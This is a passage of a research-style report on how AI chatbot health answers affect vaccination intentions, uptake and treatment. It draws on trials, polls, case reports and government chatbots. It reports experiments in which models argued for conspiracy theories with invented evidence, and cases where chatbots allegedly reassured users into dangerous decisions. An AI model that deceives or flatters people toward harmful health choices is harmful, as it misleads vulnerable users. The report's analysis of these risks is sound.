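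The parents also differed in how willing they were to vaccinate at the start. In Hou's trial, 74% of the chatbot group were already willing, so many were held back by cost, supply or not having got round to it. A reminder and a clinic's details can help with some of these problems. Most of Sehgal's parents did not plan to vaccinate at all. On average, their most important reason was side effects, followed by a feeling that the vaccine was a family decision, and a booking link doesn't address either concern.

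### The gap between intention and uptake

In the trials, changes in intention did not match changes in uptake. In China, vaccinations and bookings rose while willingness did not change significantly. In Hong Kong, people who used the app became keener to get a COVID-19 vaccine than those on the waiting list, at least at first, but very few in either group were vaccinated.

A change in intention usually carries over only partly into behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by a d of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. For vaccines, *Increasing Vaccination* (Brewer and colleagues, 2017) concluded that reminders, appointments and other direct help raise uptake more reliably than attempts to change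 what people think and feel. Both reviews predate LLM chatbots, but the trials since then fit them fairly well.

Sehgal and colleagues found no significant effect on uptake, but their trial could have missed a useful one. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who have the vaccine and n is the number of people in each group. On day 45, about 223 parents per group answered the survey, and 9% of all respondents said their child had now been to get the vaccine. The formula gives a difference of about 8 percentage points. Even the increase in vaccinations and bookings together in Hou's trial was only 5 points. Children in the usual-style chatbot group in fact had 1.72 times the odds of vaccination of those whose parents saw no message, but the confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which covers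 a slight fall as well as a tripling.

So a brief chat might raise HPV vaccination by a percentage point or two without any of these trials detecting it. A wrong answer could lower it by as much and be just as hard to detect. If a false answer reduced the share of parents who vaccinate from 90% to 89%, the same formula gives a trial size of about 14,000 parents in each group to detect the drop.

### False posts and misleading true ones

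Most research on how false vaccine claims affect intentions has used material written by people. The best-known experiment is *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA* (Loomba et al., 2021). Most of its 8,001 participants saw five social media posts with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, and the rest saw factual posts. Relative to the factual posts, the misinformation lowered the share who would "definitely" have the vaccine by about six percentage points in each country.

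Some of those six points may come from the factual posts raising intentions. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* also notes that the experiment took place in September 2020, when nobody could yet get the vaccine. People's views on it were therefore probably less settled than parents' views on the measles vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, covers this and similar experiments and concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

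A small effect on each reader can matter if there are enough readers. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) counted views on Facebook and found that few people saw posts that fact-checkers had marked as false. They also estimated how the posts affected vaccination intentions. They tested a selection of vaccine stories in experiments with 18,725 people, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and multiplied each link's effect per view by its number of views.

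Flagged falsehoods reduced intentions to get vaccinated more per view. But unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines reduced them 46 times as much in total, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, because far more people saw those stories. The best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines harm health. Many of these stories were accurate, like the *Chicago Tribune* one about the doctor's death. The total is an estimate of the effect on intentions, based partly on software predictions, and nobody observed whether readers went on to refuse a vaccine.

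An AI answer could do similar harm even if every sentence in it were true, for instance by describing a real death after vaccination without mentioning that nobody has linked the two.

### Why nobody has tested false AI answers about vaccines

No published experiment seems to have had an AI give people false or sceptical vaccine information and then measured whether they intended to vaccinate. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review from October 2026, relies on a tourism study to show that false AI answers can change decisions. Wrong travel information from ChatGPT shifted people's plans in the direction of the error. The students in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* discussed flu vaccination with ChatGPT, but its replies countered the inaccurate information they were checking.

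Ethics is probably one reason for the gap. Researchers may deceive people about a vaccine only if they correct the falsehood before the session ends. They can measure intention before the correction, but not the effect the falsehood would have had on uptake. They can only study that effect indirectly, by learning why accurate AI conversations change beliefs and asking whether the same process would work for inaccurate ones.

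### Facts as the active ingredient

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to identify what makes these conversations work. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had GPT-4 argue against it, and measured belief before and after on a 0–100 scale. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

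| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In those conversations, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the others. People whose belief had fallen also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic for the change.

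The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with one message tailored to the person's belief. The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. This matters for health questions because many people read one answer and leave. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, but even among those with low trust, belief fell by nearly 11 points more than in a control group.

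The experiments were too small to rule out moderate effects of the other features. Each comparison in the first experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. In another experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its effect on their view of a policy by 6.8 points. People may also defend an opinion about policy more than a belief about what happened. The instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including sources, precise figures and reasoned argument, so it is unclear which matters most.

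### Whether false facts work as well as true ones

People usually can't check a claim in the middle of a conversation, so an invented trial with a precise death count might persuade them as well as a real one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing this. In each of its four experiments, a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about.

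With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief in a theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of the two effects could be due to chance. A second AI system checked the claims against the web and rated 23% of those made for the theories as false, compared with 5% of those made against them. People rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and its arguments as stronger. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o backed the idea with invented evidence.

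True arguments did have one advantage, in that they produced large shifts more often. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. It now raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before, and was almost as effective as before at arguing against them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief still rose on average because the model could select true details and leave out their context. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Allen and colleagues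 found the same thing on Facebook, where true stories could do harm through what they implied.

These experiments suggest that false claims can persuade people who are unsure, including many hesitant parents, about as well as true ones can. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary errors, because the researchers had told the models to argue for a falsehood, and GPT-4o made about a dozen relevant claims per conversation to support it. A chatbot that gets one fact about the measles vaccine wrong will usually surround the error with accurate statements in favour of vaccination. The nearest everyday equivalent is a chatbot that goes along with a sceptical user over several messages, as Grok 4.3 did in Timoneda's audit.

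Newer models responded differently when they were told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but the experiment does not show how often any of the four models would mislead a parent who simply asked a question.

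The false beliefs were also easy to undo. In the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the first had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 15 points, to slightly below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. But these corrections came within minutes and addressed each false claim in turn. A parent who gets a wrong answer about a vaccine receives no such correction unless they ask someone else, such as a nurse or doctor, as half of the parents in Hou's chatbot group did.

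## Health decisions in everyday life after consulting AI

People decide for themselves when to ask a chatbot, and many then see a doctor, who may correct a wrong answer or accept it. The evidence on what people do after consulting a chatbot comes from one large randomised trial, several surveys and a handful of case reports. None of them measures how many people false answers have harmed.

### A trial in a Chinese hospital

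*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan Province in June 2025. When an adult booked an appointment online with one of 117 doctors, the researchers randomly assigned the appointment to include a chatbot link or not. Patients with the link could describe their symptoms to the chatbot and ask it questions before the visit, which was on average a day after booking. The researchers compared the medical records of 11,666 completed visits.

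Patients had a link to the chatbot for 5,828 visits and used it before 998 of them (17.1%). Offering the link still changed what happened at the hospital. About 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test. The table shows how these and other outcomes changed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect among users |
|---|---|---|
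| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 (borderline) | −7 |

The effects of the offer are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the 83% who ignored the link. If the link changed nothing for people who ignored it, the whole effect must have come from the users:

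4.6 = 0.171 × effect among users

The effect among users is then 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27 points. The same calculation for tests gives 2.7 / 0.171, or about 16 points.

Dividing by take-up assumes that the offer affected patients only through the chatbot. That may not be quite true, because the hospital also sent patients a message urging them to use it, which might have led some to think harder about their questions or ask a different chatbot. If the message made non-users 1 point less likely to get a prescription, the effect among users would be about 22 points instead of 27.

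The division also widens the margin of error. The group sizes imply a margin of at least 1.2 points on the 4.6, which becomes about 7 points on the 27. The result applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, who were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Others might have responded differently if someone had persuaded them to try it.

An effect of 27 points is surprisingly large for such brief contact. The 956 visits analysed included 1,192 exchanges, so at least three-quarters of these users sent one message and read one reply. But consultations at the hospital last about nine minutes, and patients book directly with specialists, with no family doctor to advise them first. Among users who answered a survey, 80.6% said they had told the doctor about the chatbot. The changes were much larger among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere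 than among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions.

Another 62 doctors saw no patients with the link. Both groups of doctors gave similar treatment to patients without the link, so the doctors don't seem to have changed their general practice. The difference between the two groups disappeared when the trial ended.

### Slanted advice

The changes in treatment went in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each mention of a medicine or test in the chatbot's replies. The chatbot attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. It usually raised these subjects itself. Medicines other than antibiotics and traditional remedies came up in 11.4% of the patients' messages and 58.9%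 of the replies.

The researchers sent the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When these models mentioned a test, they all recommended it without reservation at least 92% of the time, but their rates for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues think this slant towards tests comes from developers' fear of lawsuits, since a company might be blamed for recommending a harmful drug but is unlikely to be blamed for suggesting a blood test that someone else pays for. The variation between models suggests that developers' choices matter, but a cautious adviser who cannot examine the patient might also reasonably suggest a test before a drug.

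The researchers did not grade the replies for accuracy. A warning about the side effects of antibiotics can be correct, and it would mislead only if it left out something important, such as the danger of leaving a serious infection untreated. So the trial shows that slanted AI advice can change treatment, but not that false advice did.

The study also does not show whether patients were better or worse off. Doctors in China prescribe antibiotics too often, so patients probably didn't need some of the antibiotics they went without, but they may have needed others. The extra tests could have found disease early or wasted money. Total spending did not change significantly. The small fall in return visits could mean that patients recovered sooner or that they were less inclined to come back.

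The trial is another example of stated intentions not matching behaviour. In the survey, 84.5% of patients who had been offered the chatbot said they would follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. But according to the records, both groups bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests at about the same rates. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer in the chatbot group than in the others, so the difference in intentions may partly reflect who replied.

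At visits three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, although the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The difference in testing was borderline significant. If it is real, a short exchange may have a lasting effect on what people ask for, or the patients may have gone on to use other chatbots.

A parent can skip a child's vaccination without consulting anyone, whereas the hospital's patients needed a doctor's agreement to change their prescriptions.

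### Why AI users are more likely to believe the autism myth

In KFF's May 2026 poll, 35% of weekly AI health users leaned towards the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 20% of non-users. The gap could arise because AI misleads people, because people who already doubt vaccines turn to AI, or because something else makes people both doubt vaccines and use AI.

If AI caused the whole gap, it would have to persuade, on balance, nearly one in five of the weekly users who would otherwise reject the claim (15 out of 80). That seems unlikely, because chatbots nearly always refute this myth in audits. Some chatbots go along with a sceptical user in a long conversation, but few people are likely to have such conversations about vaccines.

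The nearly flat trend in KFF's polls is only weak evidence that AI has little effect on belief in the autism claim. The share of adults who leaned towards the claim was 24% in June 2023, 24% in January 2025 and 26% in May 2026, while use of AI for health grew rapidly. The 26% average implies that about 27% of people who use AI for health occasionally, but less than weekly, believe the claim. If AI caused all of the differences in belief between occasional users, weekly users and non-users, the growth in use since June 2024 would have raised belief among all adults by only about 2.5 points. The margin of error for the change between two such polls is about 4 points, so the polls could not distinguish an effect of that size from none.

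Trends in other myths fit less well with the idea that AI misleads people. Belief that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose most, from 20% in June 2023 to 27% in May 2026, but KFF does not report a link between this belief and AI use, as it does for the measles and mRNA myths. Belief that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA fell from 30% to 24% in thirteen months, even though weekly AI users are more likely than non-users to believe it.

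People with doubts may well turn to AI. More than a third of AI health users told KFF that a major reason they used it was that they felt comfortable looking things up privately, and 21% of recent users in Gallup's poll had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Someone who is unsure about a vaccine has more reason to ask about it than someone who is certain. 4% of adults call the autism claim "definitely true" and 22% call it "probably true", so most of those who lean towards it are unsure.

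Lacking a trusted doctor could lead people both to doubt vaccines and to ask a chatbot. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) reports that 39% of people without a trusted provider lean towards the autism claim, compared with 24% of those with one. But this can explain only a little of the 15-point gap in belief between weekly AI users and non-users. Suppose 30% of weekly users and 10% of non-users lack a trusted provider, which would fit the overall figure of 16%. Multiplying that 20-point difference by the 15-point difference in belief between people with and without a provider accounts for 3 points of the gap.

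Social media use may explain more. Age, education, ethnicity and party cannot account for the whole gap, because KFF controlled for them.

The largest part of the explanation is probably that people with doubts turn to AI, though social media and the lack of a trusted doctor probably contribute too. Researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly to see whether the doubts or the AI use came first, but KFF interviews a new sample each time.

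### People who don't see a doctor afterwards

A doctor or nurse can correct a wrong AI answer only if the person consults them. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year did not follow up with a health professional. Among those who had asked about mental health, 58% did not.

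Young adults were the least likely to see a professional after consulting AI. KFF found that 36% of people under 30 had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a professional afterwards, so more than half of these young users did not follow up. Young users were also the most likely to say they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

These figures don't measure how many people were harmed. Someone who only asked how much protein is in an egg had no reason to see a doctor afterwards. People who did see a doctor may have planned the visit anyway and may never have mentioned what the chatbot wrote.

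Gallup's survey comes closer to measuring a decision. It asked whether people had not gone to "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users said yes, which they estimate represents 14 million adults.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey's other figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports 66 million AI health users, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The larger estimate may come from a broader group, since the question's listed sample is 2,407 people, or 43% of the 5,660 surveyed. West Health also states that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but this is probably the share who answered no, which would include people who had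 never planned to see one.

Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary. In the same survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. These are users' own judgements, and a person who stayed at home can't easily know what a doctor would have found. Researchers could check the records in the Chinese trial, and there the chatbot did not make people more likely to miss their appointments. However, those patients had already booked.

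### What case reports can show

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride), he had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He bought sodium bromide online after consulting ChatGPT and used it instead of salt for three months.

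Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him in hospital against his will. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3. He recovered over three weeks and was still well without antipsychotic medicine two weeks after he went home.

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with the AI. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The answer the man read may therefore have been chemically correct and become dangerous only when he applied it to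 food.

It is also hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. The man had studied nutrition, distilled his own water and followed an extremely restrictive diet before he fell ill. Without ChatGPT, he might have found bromide on a web page or given up on the idea. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by citing its terms, under which people should not use its services to diagnose or treat a health condition.

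It may now be rare for chatbots to suggest bromide to someone who wants to cut salt. In October 2026, Illingworth reported in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* that he had put the man's question to four chatbots and none did. He thought the remaining problem was what their answers left out.

The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in 2025. According to the report, ChatGPT helped her cut her daily epilepsy medicine, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams towards zero, and its replies played down the warning signs she described. Doctors considered the reduction dangerous because it could bring on seizures. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents are suing OpenAI.

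In the other case, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He claims he consulted GPT-4o for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). The chatbot allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He turned out to have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

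A well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it came about. If the accounts are right, Wan's and Winters's cases suggest that the danger can build up over months of reassurance. An audit that collects one answer per question would miss this. But a lawsuit presents one side's account, and even a complete chat log could not show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some people with epilepsy die suddenly even while taking their medicine.

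Individual cases cannot show how common harm is. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so some will fall seriously ill soon after a conversation even if every answer is perfect. If one user in a million were seriously harmed by an answer each week, there would be a few hundred victims a week, and nearly all of them could go unreported. Doctors also publish unusual cases, such as bromide poisoning, which is memorable because it is so rare. Harm from a missed vaccination is harder to trace to an answer. If an unvaccinated child catches measles two years after the conversation, the parents may not remember which answer first made them hesitate.

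### How many vaccinations wrong answers might cost

No one has measured how many vaccinations are lost to wrong AI answers, but a rough calculation shows what the number depends on. It multiplies the number of people who ask by the share of answers that are wrong, the share of people whom a wrong answer persuades, and the change in uptake among them. It then subtracts the vaccinations gained from correct answers:

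net loss = N × e × w × u − N × (1 − e) × c × u

N is the number of people asking, e is the share of answers that wrongly discourage vaccination, w and c are the shares of people persuaded by a wrong and a correct answer, and u is the change in uptake among those persuaded. The example below covers American parents deciding on a child's first measles vaccination over one year.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
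|---|---|---|
| Babies born each year | 3.6 million | Measured |
| Parents who use AI for health at least monthly | 29% | Measured by KFF for all adults; assumed for these parents |
| Share of those who ask about the measles vaccine | 10% | Assumed |
| Answers that wrongly discourage vaccination (e) | 2% | Assumed |
| Persuaded by a wrong answer (w) | 20% | Assumed |
| Persuaded by a correct answer (c) | 2% | Assumed |
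| Change in uptake among those persuaded (u) | 20 points | Assumed from a measured correlation |

The first three lines give the number of parents who ask (N), about 100,000. The share persuaded by a correct answer is low because most parents already plan to vaccinate.

The estimated change in uptake comes from KFF's May 2026 poll, in which 22% of parents had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine. Of those parents, 57% leaned towards the autism claim, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. These figures imply that about 35% of parents who lean towards the claim have skipped or delayed a vaccine, compared with about 15% of the rest. This 20-point difference probably overstates the claim's effect on uptake, because some parents may have skipped a vaccine for another reason and come to believe the claim later, and children whose doses were delayed may still get them.

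With these inputs, wrong answers cost 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 80 vaccinations, and correct answers add about 390. Changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

| Scenario | Lost to wrong answers | Gained from correct answers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs above | 80 | 390 | +310 |
| 20% of answers wrong | 800 | 320 | −480 |
| Correct answers persuade only 0.2% | 80 | 40 | −40 |

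The calculation therefore does not show whether AI answers raise or lower vaccination overall. With the other inputs unchanged, vaccination falls once more than c / (c + w) of answers, or about 9%, are wrong. If correct and wrong answers persuaded equal shares of parents, vaccination would fall only if more than half the answers were wrong. Chatbot trials provide little evidence for estimating c, because they have not established how much a brief, accurate conversation changes uptake.

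An error rate from an audit, such as the 50% of answers that experts rated problematic in the stress test of five chatbots, would be a poor substitute for the assumed 2%. Auditors choose their questions, often to provoke mistakes, and they count faults that would not discourage anyone from vaccinating, such as a missing caveat or a broken link. An answer that exaggerates a vaccine's benefits is also wrong, but it might raise uptake.

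*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a self-diagnosis study by Zada and colleagues in which experts and lay people both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct. The review notes that the study did not measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late, so it shows only that the answers could mislead.

Even an accurate average error rate could give the wrong total for missed vaccinations, because the parents who get the worst answers may also be the easiest to dissuade. Suppose that 90,000 of the parents are confident about vaccines, get wrong answers 1% of the time and are persuaded by 15% of those answers. The other 10,000 are hesitant, ask leading questions, get wrong answers 11% of the time and are persuaded by 65% of them. The average error rate is still 2% and the average share persuaded is still 20%, but wrong answers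 now lead to 170 missed vaccinations instead of 80.

The calculation also compares asking an AI with getting no information at all. Many of these parents would otherwise have looked on social media or asked a relative, and might have got a worse answer. The fair comparison is with those sources, but nobody has measured how often they give parents wrong answers about vaccines.

Even 480 missed vaccinations would be about one for every 7,500 babies born, far too few for a national survey to detect. They could still matter if the unvaccinated children lived close together, since measles spreads easily through a school or congregation with low coverage. Missed vaccinations could also come in bursts, because a change to a chatbot's model affects everyone who uses it. If half of the 100,000 parents used the same chatbot, and a faulty update made it discourage vaccination in every answer for a month,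 this would lead to about 170 missed vaccinations, twice as many as a steady 2% error rate would cause in a year.

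## Errors in health agencies' own AI tools and reports

Doctors and AI companies often advise people who doubt a chatbot's answer to check it with a health agency. That works only if the agency is right, but agencies have run chatbots that made mistakes, and at least two governments have published health reports citing studies that don't exist. The problem is harder in the United States, where the government has built a chatbot to answer only from official sources, and one official page, on vaccines and autism, now misleads readers.

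### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site's chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions, and that Google is the technology partner. At launch it only gave information, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the president also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. People who use the site to renew a document may well start asking the chatbot about their health too.

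Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the government's AI chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects within about a day of its launch. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she reports that it got some right and some wrong. She points out that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

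The 37 questions that Gounder, a doctor, asked the chatbot can't give a reliable error rate. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, the margin of error could be up to 16 percentage points either way. The chatbot's behaviour was also changing. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that it contradicted the president about grocery prices on the first morning, refused the same question that afternoon and was answering such questions again by evening. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Anyone who repeats Gounder's questions now may get different results.

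Neither the White House nor the health department seems to have responded publicly to her test. The White House promised in a general statement to keep updating the site to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). It did not explain the refusals, and it is unclear whether officials had changed the settings.

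An official chatbot can still correct officials. In August 2026 the president claimed that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. The America.gov chatbot said there was no such requirement, explaining that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It could correct the president because the CDC's documents contradicted him. On autism, however, the CDC's own page now supports doubts about vaccine safety.

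### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, a CDC web page told the public that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient, as Good Morning America reported. The CDC replaced that page on 19 November. In the first key point of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC now says that denying that vaccines cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because research has not ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. In the second, it says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The page still had this wording in April 2026.

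The CDC page still has the old statement, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", as a heading, now with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, the CDC kept the heading under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

No vaccine could meet the standard implied by the argument that studies have not ruled out a link with autism, because a study can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. It can show how large the effect could plausibly be. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, estimated that those who had the MMR vaccine received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with an increase of at most about 2%. Roughly 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about 2 additional cases per 10,000 children.

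The page acknowledges that official reviews found strong evidence against a link with the MMR vaccine, but criticises the studies behind those reviews. Its argument relies mainly on vaccines given in the first year of life, such as the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The US Institute of Medicine wrote in 2012 that the evidence on that vaccine was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link.

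That quotation is accurate, and researchers have studied each of the early vaccines less thoroughly than MMR. But they have also looked for effects of the ingredients and of the total amount of vaccine children receive, and found no link with autism. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed research published up to 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link with any vaccine, a conclusion the CDC page does not report.

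The page also notes that a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but it singles out one result from the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The study examined 50 conditions. Even if aluminium had no effect on any of them, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" results on average, and dividing the children by year of birth would produce more.

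Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, defended the new page to CBS News as a "common-sense update" in line with transparency and "gold standard science". *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, from a fact-checking project at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, concludes that the revised page is itself misleading. The page cites the Data Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of official information, as the reason for the change. Four days later, the toxicologist Erica Larson (2025) sent HHS a formal complaint asking it to correct the errors and take the page down. HHS also promised new research into the causes of autism, but by August 2026 that research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

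### Faithful to the source and still wrong

A chatbot that summarised the CDC page accurately would mislead a parent. Making the model keep closely to a trusted document, the usual remedy for false answers, would make this answer worse.

Suppose people ask an official chatbot 100 questions, the official source is right on 95 of them, and whenever the chatbot's answer differs from the source, exactly one of the two is right. The table shows the effect of making the chatbot follow its sources more closely.

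| Questions | Correct answers if it follows sources 90% of the time | Correct answers if it follows them 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95 where the source is right | 85.5 | 94.05 |
| 5 where the source is wrong | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All 100 | 86 | 94.1 |

Limiting a government chatbot to official sources raises overall accuracy by 8 points, so it is reasonable if most of them are sound. But on the five questions where the source is wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls from 10% to 1%. If those five are about vaccines, the chatbot could do harm even though its average score improves.

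Auditors can also miss errors that come from the agency itself. A grader who checks only whether the cited page supports each statement, as one team did with Google's AI Overviews, would mark an answer that repeated the CDC's claim as supported. The largest benchmark of vaccine questions took its correct answers from official guidance and published research, which works only while the two agree. An audit of a government chatbot needs graders who judge the answers against the research itself, or against reviews from bodies the government does not control.

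It is also hard to predict what a chatbot would take from the CDC page. Retrieval software often splits a page into passages and gives the model those that best match the question. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the software might select the heading, which is correct, or the key point that contradicts the heading. A chatbot could therefore cite the CDC for either answer.

Nobody seems to have compared chatbots that use the page with chatbots that do not. The closest is the University of Pennsylvania's informal test, in which ChatGPT rejected the autism link. Ross reports that ChatGPT also cited the CDC for the schedule of two measles doses. So it could use the CDC's advice without adopting the CDC's new position, although Ross does not report whether it had retrieved the autism page. A proper comparison would ask one model the same questions many times, both with and without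 the page. Comparing America.gov with ChatGPT would not isolate the page's effect, because the two differ in much more than their sources.

In early 2026 realfood.gov, the US government site for the new dietary guidelines, linked to Grok for questions about nutrition. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that Grok contradicted the guidelines and suggested foods to insert into the rectum. Grok may sometimes have been closer to the evidence where it disagreed with the guidelines. The agencies did not answer questions about safeguards.

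### The WHO's chatbots

In April 2024 the WHO launched S.A.R.A.H., an animated digital health worker, to talk about healthy habits, mental health and common diseases in eight languages. It used GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021. Bloomberg reported the month it launched that S.A.R.A.H. had described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in trials, although US regulators had approved it in 2023. S.A.R.A.H. also made up names and addresses of clinics in San Francisco.

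Retrieval could have prevented S.A.R.A.H.'s error about lecanemab. The clinics were made up, and fabrications are more dangerous in a tool meant to direct people to care. Bloomberg's two examples do not show how often S.A.R.A.H. made mistakes, and neither was about vaccines.

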